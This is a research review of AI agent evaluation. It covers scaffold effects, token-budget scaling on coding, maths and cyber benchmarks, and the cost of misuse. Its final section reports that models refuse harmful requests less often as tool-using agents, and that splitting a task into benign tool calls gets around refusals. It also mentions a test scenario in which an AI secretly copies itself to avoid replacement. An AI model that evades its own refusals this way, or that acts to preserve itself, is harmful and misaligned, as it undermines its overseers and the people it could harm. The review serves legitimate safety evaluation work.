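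*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested the common belief among programmers that a company's model works best in the company's own scaffold. It used 80 tasks from a private collection that the models could not have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's agent software and 50.0% in deepagents, a scaffold that works with models from several companies. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's Codex and 54.4% in deepagents. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but the experiment does not show that the scaffolds are equal, because the uncertainty range for Opus runs from 10 points worse to 7.5 points better in Anthropic's software.

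The average for Opus conceals two opposite results. In Anthropic's software it did 9.0 points worse on the 61 tasks that involved changes to large code repositories, and 23.7 points better on the 19 short contest problems. Weighted by the number of tasks, these nearly cancel:

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.25 points.

Arjmandi shuffled the labels of the two kinds of task and found a probability of 0.003 that a contrast this large would arise by chance. However, Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, and GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern. The contrast is worth testing in a new experiment, but it is a weak basis for choosing a scaffold.

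Liu and Han reran the same model in the same scaffold, a control that most earlier studies had lacked. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which annotators expected to take a programmer over an hour, they counted how many changed from solved to unsolved or back between two runs.

| What changed between the two runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) |
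|---|---|
| Nothing (a rerun) | 13% |
| The scaffold | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

The agents' behaviour showed the same pattern as the scores. A model edited much the same files after a change of scaffold as it did in a rerun, whereas switching to a different model more often changed which files were edited. On a larger set of 445 tasks, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, and most differences for individual models were within 5 points.

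The two clear exceptions both involved OpenCode. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks in both runs, but by less than 2 points on the larger set. Testing with either model alone would have produced a clear but misleading ranking of the scaffolds.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reached a similar result with three models whose weights anyone can download, tested on 642 programming tasks. Across three scaffolds, scores varied by at most 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but by up to 7.5 for Inkling. The choice of model accounted for 2.7% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold for 0.3%. However, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved over 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could have raised their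 scores only slightly.

### Equal averages on different tasks

Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks in each of two scaffolds, but only 30 of the solved tasks are the same. The average scores are identical, but the model can solve 70 tasks if both scaffolds are tried. An evaluator who tries only one would miss 20 of them.

Hardy and colleagues found signs of this in the leaderboard data. They split the variation in outcomes into parts due to the model, the scaffold, the task and their combinations. They estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depended more on the scaffold than on the model, though neither clearly had the larger effect on the overall averages. A scaffold can therefore help with some tasks and hurt with others without being better in general.

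They also measured how far two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, which they call inter-scaffold reliability:

ρ = (V_M + V_MT/n) / (V_M + V_MT/n + V_MS + V_R/n)

Here n is the number of tasks, and V_M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. V_MT is the variance that depends on the combination of model and task, V_MS is the variance that depends on the combination of model and scaffold, and V_R is the remaining variance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. As n grows, the terms divided by n vanish and ρ approaches V_M / (V_M + V_MS), so adding tasks cannot remove the disagreement that comes from pairing models with scaffolds. The estimates ranged from 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. They are rough because most benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds.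 The interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost zero to 0.577.

Liu and Han looked for the same pattern and did not find it. They took tasks that only one of two scaffolds solved in each of two runs. If each scaffold had its own strengths, the same one should have succeeded both times. That happened on 5 tasks, while on 7 the successful scaffold changed between runs. The test is weak with so few tasks, but the result fits their finding that switching scaffolds changes no more outcomes than rerunning the same one.

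The two results can both be right, because the leaderboard mostly compares a general scaffold with a specialised one, while Liu and Han compared three mature coding products that all give the model a command line. An evaluator may learn as much from running one scaffold twice as from running two that are as similar as these products, but a second scaffold that works differently can reveal abilities that repeat runs would miss.

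Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, separated these cases with up to 128 attempts per task. They had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite a scaffold, guided by earlier scores and transcripts, and compared the result with the original. On LawBench, where the model has to name the criminal charges in a case, the new scaffold raised the single-attempt success rate by 25 percentage points. With 64 attempts per task, however, the old scaffold solved 53 of 100 tasks and the new one solved 56. The new scaffold solved 49 of the tasks the old one had solved, missed the other 4, and solved 7 that the old one had not. Most of the improvement came from the model more reliably solving tasks it could already solve sometimes.

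One question about the film *Blow Out* went differently. The original scaffold had the model search twice with essentially the same question, and in 128 attempts it never found the page about the film's producer. The new scaffold had the model search for the name it had just discovered, and it found the page in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122. More attempts with the old scaffold would not have helped, because its fixed search procedure was the obstacle.

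### Why the studies disagree

Large effects tend to appear when one scaffold lacks something the task needs. Starace's ReAct had no search tool, and the old scaffold in the *Blow Out* case could not follow up on what it found. When both scaffolds provide what the task needs, as coding products now do, success rates mostly differ by a few points. METR's 8-point gain from its own scaffold work in 2024 is also one of these smaller effects.

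How much of a scaffold is essential depends on the type of task. A command line is enough for most software repairs, since the model can use it to read files, edit them and run tests. Other tasks need more from the scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026) attributes 58% of the variation in outcomes on medical tasks to the model, 12% to the scaffold, 12% to the pairing of the two and 18% to chance, but the scaffold's share reached 25% in one of its four environments. On *ProductWebBench* (2026), a test of building and changing websites, changing the scaffold moved the average score by about 8 points with one model and 10.5 with another. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that the best scaffold varied across three collections of tasks for four of five models. The fifth, Kimi K3, did best with the openJiuwen scaffold on all three, by 5.6 to 11.1 points.

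The quality of the baseline can outweigh every other factor. Liu and Han cite a comparison of five scaffolds in which one scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. That difference doesn't reflect the quality of the scaffold's design, so a researcher who connects a rival's scaffold carelessly will find a large effect from replacing it.

Limits on how much text a model can take in or produce have a similar result. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a change in how a scaffold handles a context window that is filling up. With a window of only 20,480 tokens, the change raised the number of programming tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a wide window, results on the same benchmark were close with and without the change. OpenCode's trouble with Qwen3.8-27B probably had a related cause. When a reply reached the maximum length,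 Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended this way, and all but one failed. A tight token budget is unlikely to explain METR's null result, because METR also ran a check with 32 million tokens.

Chance produces some of the reported effects and hides some real ones. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), where agents write whole programs from scratch, GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks with one scaffold and 12 with another. The difference is 18 percentage points, but it comes from only 17 tasks with one run of each. At the rate of disagreement Liu and Han observed, a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. A comparison on 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. A small study that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

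Developers can also tune a model to a scaffold by training it there. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this may be why Claude models did so well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, though they cannot show it. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on transcripts from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, but the effect appears to be small for leading commercial models. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set of tasks, Claude Code led by about 2 points.

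A developer who tests a model in one competent coding scaffold will therefore probably get a score within a few points of what the model would get in other such scaffolds. The developer can't assume this for tasks where the scaffold lacks a necessary tool, a way to recover from errors or enough room to work, or for pairings of model and scaffold that no one has tested.

### Whether stronger models need scaffolds less

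Starace preregistered the prediction that scaffolds would matter less with each generation of models, which would simplify risk assessment, and found it only half true. On the easy questions, the gap between scaffolds shrank from 25 points to 3 as the Claude models got stronger, but on the harder ones it was as large for Opus as for Haiku. The scaffolds also differed in their tools, which makes this weaker evidence about loops. The result still shows that a strong model can perform much worse in a poor set-up.

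Coding tests give more support to the prediction. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* comparison, Inkling was the weakest of the three models and the only one with a large gap. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's editing tools, then its command line, then replaced the whole scaffold with a release from a year earlier. Each time, Claude Opus 5's score stayed within one task of its usual 35 or 36 out of 45. A model of that strength can evidently work around a missing tool if another tool can do the same job.

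Weak models can gain a lot from scaffolds that stronger models write for them. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that such scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score by 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some of the scaffolds contained programs that used fixed rules to solve the benchmark's questions, so part of the gain came from the stronger model's work. Kim and colleagues found that an optimised scaffold let an 8-billion-parameter model beat a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family on a set of research questions. But on the hard questions in that set, the larger model in the plain scaffold stayed ahead no matter how many attempts each model had.

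Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so, but acknowledge that future models might build the tools they need themselves. Current evidence suggests that strong models depend less on the details of a coding scaffold. However, *Zero2Repo* found gaps of three tasks for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Chance may explain these gaps, but they are a reason not to consider the question settled for the current generation.

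### When success is equal but cost is not

Two scaffolds with the same success rate can still present different risks if one is much cheaper, because a fixed sum of money then buys more attempts. If each attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and is independent of the others, a budget B gives a chance of at least one success of

1 − (1 − p)^(B/c)

Take a difficult task on which an agent succeeds in 2% of attempts, and a person with $100 to spend.

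| Cost per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 10 | 18% |
| $2.50 | 40 | 55% |
| $0.25 | 400 | over 99.9% |

If an evaluation reported only the 2%, all three scaffolds would appear equally capable. The second row corresponds to a fourfold saving, which is about the largest that Liu and Han measured between production scaffolds. The last row corresponds to the fortyfold gap in tokens that Vats and Golev reported.

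The last row is an unlikely case. Its token counts are doubtful, and a fortyfold difference in tokens is a smaller difference in money, because most of an agent's tokens are repeated history, which providers charge for at a reduced rate. When Liu and Han priced each type of token separately, the most expensive scaffold cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but less than 10% more with Claude Opus 5.5. Arjmandi estimated that a solved task cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much in deepagents as in Anthropic's software. But 58 runs on the Anthropic account had no usage records, so the true ratio could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on where that spending belonged.

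The calculation also assumes that the person can recognise a success. It is easy to tell whether a stolen password works, but a subtle error in a chemical procedure is hard to spot. Repeated attempts also don't help where the chance of success is zero. On a chemistry benchmark in Kim and colleagues' experiments, 68 of 100 tasks remained unsolved after 64 attempts each in the optimised scaffold.

Within these limits, cost affects who can do harm and how often. A developer might judge an ability tolerable because using it takes thousands of dollars and expert attention. A cheaper scaffold can undermine that judgement without changing the model or its benchmark score, and it can spread quickly. Gundlach and colleagues note that the code for Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026, and argue that if a scaffold that works well with many models leaked, it could improve all of them at once.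 They therefore want developers to protect scaffolds as well as model weights.

If evaluators give every scaffold the same token budget, an agent in a scaffold that uses more tokens may run out before it finishes, and they may record a lack of tokens as a lack of ability. Arjmandi's experiment had a comparable problem with time. Opus in deepagents hit the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs, against one run in Anthropic's software, but it had already produced a correct solution in 11 of those 32. If Arjmandi had counted every unfinished run as a failure, deepagents would have scored about 7 points lower.

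## Measurements that raise the compute budget

Researchers keep the model and scaffold fixed and let the agent use more tokens to see how much ability a smaller token budget would miss. The agent can use the extra tokens for one long attempt, building on its earlier work and correcting its mistakes, or for many separate attempts that each start from scratch.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

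With a budget for k independent attempts, the earlier formula for the chance of at least one success becomes 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p = 5% and k = 20, the chance is 64%. Reaching 95% takes 59 attempts. An evaluator who runs the task once will most likely record a failure, even though someone who runs it 20 times would probably succeed at least once.

The gain still depends on recognising the attempt that worked. Picking one of the 20 results at random succeeds 5% of the time, the same as making a single attempt. Real targets may also limit the number of tries. A bank may lock an account after a few wrong passwords, whereas an evaluator can reset a test server after every failure.

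An average score over many tasks doesn't show how much repeated attempts will help. Suppose an agent scores 5% on a set of 100 tasks. If it has a 5% chance of solving each task on every attempt, 20 attempts per task will solve about 64 tasks. If it always solves the same five and never solves the others, 20 attempts per task will still solve five.

A long attempt can finish tasks that short attempts can't. If a job takes 30 million tokens of work, 30 attempts of a million tokens each will all fail. But an agent may spend most of a long attempt on a wrong idea that a fresh start would have avoided.

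### Five benchmarks and two cyber tests

The broadest test of both methods comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran three generations of Anthropic's Opus models and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series on five benchmarks, using up to 100 tasks from each. All six models worked in the same ReAct-style loop, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. When the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model.

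An agent could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but the run ended if three in a row were essentially the same. Each model made ten runs per task. In five, the feedback after each submission showed whether the answer was correct, and in the other five it showed only that the answer had been saved. A run counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if the agent later replaced that answer with a wrong one.

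McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at their own limits with scores at the budgets published evaluations usually allow. The last column of the table gives each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which puts large and small increases on the same scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
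| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Gains were small on both software benchmarks, but for different reasons. On TerminalBench, the usual budget was already close to the tested one, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly twice the tokens made almost no difference. The mathematics figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied by about 11 points either way across models.

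AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of the same research, reports much larger gains for software. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, and a similar increase improved it by about 22% on mathematics and academic questions. The two accounts give different software figures because their starting budgets differ. Many published software evaluations already allow more than a million tokens, so they capture most of the 25% gain that an evaluator who stops at a million would miss.

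The cyber tests had larger budgets. One used 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must find hidden text by exploiting a security weakness. AISI gave ten models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten were still improving at the limit. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only in runs that used 10 million tokens or more. With a cap below 10 million, AISI would have recorded those tasks as beyond any of the models.

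AISI first reported this pattern in March 2026, together with Irregular, an AI security testing company. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Irregular measured its budget in turns instead of tokens, up to 1,000, and got similar results. Older models also gained from larger budgets, but less. Both organisations used the same type of scaffold for old and new models, so the ability to use a long run seems to depend on the model, though they could not measure exactly how much the scaffold contributed. Their samples were large enough to show the trend but too small for precise success rates.

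### Capability as a curve

A single score corresponds to one point on a curve. In the notation S(m, s, b), for the score of model m in scaffold s with budget b, AISI holds m and s fixed and plots S against b. McFadyen and colleagues did not need a new set of runs for each budget. If run i first reached its final score sᵢ after κᵢ tokens, the average score at a budget of t tokens is

S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

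where N is the number of runs and the last term is 1 if the run got there within t tokens and 0 otherwise. One expensive run thus shows what would have happened under every smaller cap. This assumes that the agent would have worked in the same way with less to spend. An agent that knew it had only a million tokens might have skipped some checks and submitted earlier.

If the curve is flat at the end, a larger budget for the same agent would probably add little. If it is still rising, the final score is only a lower bound on what the agent could achieve with more compute. The ranking of two models can also change with the budget. One may lead at a million tokens because it works quickly, while the other leads at 50 million because it recovers better from mistakes.

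McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into which tasks a model can solve at all, how reliably it solves them, and how many tokens it needs. Newer models solved more tasks on every benchmark and, except on HealthBench, solved them more reliably. They saved tokens less consistently. Most of the progress therefore appears only if the budget is large enough for the harder tasks.

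### How a cap cuts off the longest tasks

A fixed token cap affects long tasks more than short ones. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 capture-the-flag tasks, AISI plotted the time a skilled person needs against the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete the task. This minimum was higher for longer tasks, which suggests that they require more tokens and that inefficient agents are only part of the cause.

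AISI describes the relationship between human time and the tokens needed for a task as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but does not state which variable the exponent applies to. If it applies to human time, a task 60 times as long needs 18 to 60 times as many tokens. If it applies to tokens, the task needs 60 to 350 times as many. The second reading fits AISI's own examples much better, which are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one.

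With an exponent of 1, the two versions agree and tokens rise in proportion to human time. The table uses 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. This rate comes from one AISI test that would take an expert about 20 hours and that no model completed with fewer than 30 million tokens.

| Human time | Tokens needed | Cap of 2.5 million | Cap of 10 million | Cap of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
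| 15 minutes | 0.4 million | Finishes | Finishes | Finishes |
| 1 hour | 1.5 million | Finishes | Finishes | Finishes |
| 4 hours | 6 million | Cut off | Finishes | Finishes |
| 8 hours | 12 million | Cut off | Cut off | Finishes |
| 20 hours | 30 million | Cut off | Cut off | Finishes |
| 40 hours | 60 million | Cut off | Cut off | Cut off |

The real boundary is much less sharp, because tasks of the same length vary widely in the tokens they need. But with the smallest token cap, even a perfect agent would seem unable to do tasks that take a person four hours.

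That rate was measured on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an agent has to break into and take over in 32 steps. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 in early 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. McFadyen and colleagues found that progress levelled off before 100 million tokens for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview already completed most of the steps. A version of Mythos Preview later became the first model to finish The Last Ones and AISI's other cyber range.

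Raising the token cap also lengthens the estimated time horizon. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours at the current frontier, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model. These horizons grew six- or sevenfold with a 20-fold larger budget. If lack of tokens were the only obstacle and the horizon scaled with tokens to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, it would have grown 8 to 20 times. The smaller increase makes sense if agents also fail some long tasks for other reasons.

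Progress also looks faster with the larger budget. Among models released over the past year, the time-horizon trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, with the smaller cap, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would double it about every 2.9 months, although AISI fitted the earlier estimate to a longer period. A low budget can therefore lead forecasters to expect capabilities too late, as the simple scaffold did for Pimpale and colleagues.

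AISI explains that the cap was low because, without it, the latest models fail too few of these tasks for a time horizon to be calculated. Only six tasks took a person eight hours or more, so the 14-hour estimate probably depends on a handful of tasks, and the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

Evaluators will need still larger budgets as horizons lengthen. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months and reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set. If the number of tokens a task needs rises in proportion to the time it takes a human, evaluators have to raise the budget about tenfold a year to keep up.

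The largest budget AISI cites comes from MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would take an engineer weeks. This is several times more tokens per hour of human work than The Last Ones required. The model may have used more than it needed, but the figure fits AISI's estimate that a week of human work takes billions of tokens. The proportional rule in the table probably understates how many tokens very long tasks need.

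### Where extra tokens help less

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. The benchmark scores a model's reply to a medical conversation against a doctor's checklist, and the model has no way to test a draft. Models often reached their best answer and then replaced it with a worse one. McFadyen and colleagues scored each run by its best submission, so a real user, who would see only the last one, would get less from the extra tokens than the curve shows.

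Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Submissions after the first raised the score by 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the agent could run code in both conditions, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Telling a model whether its exam answer is correct is unrealistic for most uses, since someone who knew the answer would not need the model. Feedback is much more realistic in cybersecurity, where the agent can see from the target whether an attack has worked, so the large cyber gains are better evidence about misuse than the large exam gains.

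METR repeated its Claude Code measurement with four times the tokens, and the horizon barely changed. This also shows that a larger budget does not always help. AISI cited METR's results in March as a reason to doubt that the cyber pattern would hold for all software tasks. The flat curve on SWE-Bench Pro supports that doubt, but the rising curve on TerminalBench counts against it.

AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. An evaluator who tests a new model only on the tasks the old one failed will miss these losses, and a developer cannot assume that the new model's curve lies above the old one's on every task.

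A flat curve can also mean that the agent stopped too early. On SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench, 92 to 100% of unsuccessful runs ended because the agent kept submitting much the same answer, with tokens still left. A larger budget would have changed nothing in these runs. An agent may fail to benefit from its budget because it leaves much of it unused or because it uses it badly, and these problems need different remedies.

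In June 2026, researchers used an optimisation task to distinguish the budget an agent is given from the amount it uses. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems a hidden judge liked, and it could request a limited number of the judge's scores as it worked. When the limit was higher, the agent used more scores in total but a smaller share of those available.

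After a passage was added to the prompt stating that the task was learnable and near-perfect results were possible, the agent got better results without using more scores, so it had been using them badly before. With GPT-5.5 in place of Opus, this passage alone raised the result from 0.13 to 0.41 on a normalised scale.

Getting the agent to continue for longer was harder. When the scaffold prompted it to keep working after each submission, it usually replied that it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half of its scores unused on average. When the scaffold withheld the final grading until the agent had used 95% of its scores, the agent wasted many on large batches that gave it little information. The best method replaced the agent after each submission with a fresh copy that received a summary and the earlier results. Together with the longer prompt, this roughly doubled performance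 at every budget.

The test covered only one kind of task, and the researchers knew that a near-perfect solution existed, which ordinary users often don't know. It still shows that raising the cap on an agent's budget is not enough to reveal what the agent could do with that budget. An evaluator also has to check how much of the budget the agent used and why it stopped.

### How to divide a large budget

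McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
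| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Ten shorter runs did better on average on every benchmark, but the margin was wide only on the two that pose questions without a working environment. On the other three, using ten runs was worthwhile only when each was fairly long. The HealthBench result depends partly on the definition of success, which was any score above the overall median of 0.38. The best of ten answers will exceed that threshold more often even if the model learns nothing between attempts.

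Newer models gained less from separate runs, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. Evaluators who divide the budget as suited last year's models can therefore underestimate this year's.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) tried to find when an agent should start over. They used 14 open-ended problems, such as writing faster code for graphics chips, in which every submission gets a numerical score. Four commercial agents, including Claude Code and Codex, each made five runs per problem with up to 100 million tokens.

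Raw scores on different problems are not comparable, so Liu and colleagues converted them into Elo ratings, the system chess players use. A rating difference of Δ means that the higher-rated side wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). Repeated independent attempts give a simple standard of comparison. If one side keeps the best of n attempts and the other the best of m, all n + m attempts have the same chance of being the best overall, so the first side wins with probability n/(n + m). Setting the two expressions equal gives

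Δ = 400 · log₁₀(n/m)

Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds 400 points on any problem. An agent whose score rises faster than this is learning from its earlier work in the same run, while one whose score rises more slowly would do better to start over.

Liu and colleagues compared four agents with the best human contestants in a programming competition, using the same problems. Several of the agents initially gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, but their progress later slowed. When Liu and colleagues pooled the problems, all four agents had fallen below that rate by the largest budgets. The slowdown came after the scaffold had condensed the record of the run a few times, so the agents may have been losing useful details. The human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

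On a shape-packing problem with a total of 100 million tokens, three medium-length runs beat one long run by 264 Elo points and ten short runs by 355, which correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. The best division will differ for other problems and models, but an evaluator who spends 100 million tokens on one attempt may still underestimate what the same number of tokens could achieve.

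AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that has a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. For the price of one long run, a user could buy 25 short ones, which would succeed at least once 72% of the time if they were independent and had the same 5% chance on every task. But only the long run can work on tasks that no short run can solve, such as the 8% in AISI's cyber set that needed at least 10 million tokens. Evaluators therefore have to try both long runs and repeated short ones.

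### Whether cost limits misuse

An individual can afford to run an agent with a budget of 50 million tokens. In AISI's March tests, a run with that limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's costs were also within an individual's means, at less than $1 per run for easy tasks, up to $20 for most hard ones and nearly $100 for a few.

Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and 5% succeed, a success costs $200 on average. On hard tasks, this cost falls and then rises as the cap on each attempt increases, because a very low cap wastes money by ending almost every run too early, and a very high one makes the evaluator pay for agents to continue long after a fatal mistake. The lowest cost per success shows what an efficient attacker would pay, provided the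 attacker can recognise success and try repeatedly.

Five attempts at each of 71 tasks make 355 runs, which cost about $3,550 per model at $10 each, and an evaluator may want to repeat them with other scaffolds and larger budgets. An attacker needs to succeed at only one task. A low budget per run may therefore be sensible for an evaluator but a poor guide to what an attacker can afford.

At much larger scales, cost restricts who can act. Assuming AISI's runs used their whole budget, a billion tokens at the same rates would cost between $200 and $1,200 per attempt, and an attack that needed hundreds of attempts could cost more than $100,000. Running thousands of agents at once would multiply that cost. Most criminals would not risk that much on an uncertain result. States and large criminal groups might, but they can also hire human experts, so the model may add less to their existing abilities.

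High-budget results still matter for the risk from everyone else, because prices fall. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, an attack that costs $100,000 today would cost $10,000 in a year and $1,000 in two. Part of that fall comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing, so the price of using one particular model may fall more slowly. This makes little difference to an attacker, who can switch to a cheaper model that does the job, unless the cheaper models refuse or have better safeguards.

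McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve partly for this reason. The expensive end shows what well-funded groups could do now, and the cheap end shows what people with little money could do. Combined with a price trend, the curve also gives a rough date for when the second group will be able to afford an ability that only the first has now. A developer's safety margin has to allow for that change.

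## Tests of whether safety behaviour survives scaffolding

A person who can afford 50 million tokens still needs a model that will carry out the harmful task. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and most safety benchmarks measure refusal in conversation. If a model refuses less often as an agent, those benchmarks understate the risk, and testing with a larger token budget would not reveal the error.

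Suppose a hospital employee asks a model for the private records of patients in a drug trial, to pass to a friend. In conversation, the model has no records to give, and it refuses. As an agent, it gets the same request along with descriptions of tools for searching records and exporting files. It can then refuse or search, and a search for trial records looks like ordinary office work. A scaffold might also split the job, so that one copy of the model runs the search and another exports a file without seeing the original request. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which sequences of individually benign tool calls together produced a harmful result in over 90% of attempts.

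Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that an agent differs from a model answering questions in its inputs, possible actions, feedback over time and internal processing. They give the example of a test that describes an AI about to be replaced, mentions that it could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. An agent in that position would receive lunch plans, office chat, a fire-safety policy and one email about a model update, and would have to notice for itself the moral choice that the test makes explicit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that only experiments can settle how well answers in conversation predict an agent's actions.

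### Harmful tasks given directly to agents

*AgentHarm* (2024) introduced an early benchmark of this kind. Its tasks require several tool calls, and the tools are harmless stand-ins for real ones. The score depends on both whether the agent refuses and whether it completes the task, because a willing but incompetent agent does little harm. Thirty percent of the tasks were withheld so that developers could not train on them. Leading models were surprisingly compliant with openly malicious requests.

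Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024) built a broader test, *Agent-SafetyBench*, with 2,000 cases in 349 simulated environments, covering eight kinds of risk. None of the 16 agents they tested scored above 60% for safety. The researchers attributed the failures to a lack of robustness and risk awareness. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) moved closer to real use by running seven models in the OpenHands scaffold on 356 tasks, with real tools inside a sealed container. The agents behaved unsafely in 51 to 73% of the situations where they had the opportunity.

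These scores show that agents built on the models of 2024 and 2025 were often unsafe. They can't show how much the scaffold contributed, because a model that fails as an agent may fail just as often in conversation. Measuring the scaffold's contribution requires testing the same request in both settings.

### The same request in chat and with tools

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on AgentHarm's harmful requests in four settings. They began with plain conversation, then added instructions written for an agent but no tools. Next they showed the models the tools but told them to reply in words, and finally they told them to carry out the requests. The table gives the share of requests each model refused.

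| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, reply in words | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
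| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |

Every model refused less often when told to act, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The agent instructions alone made little difference. Making the tools visible accounted for 23 to 62% of the total drop, even though the model was still told to answer in words.

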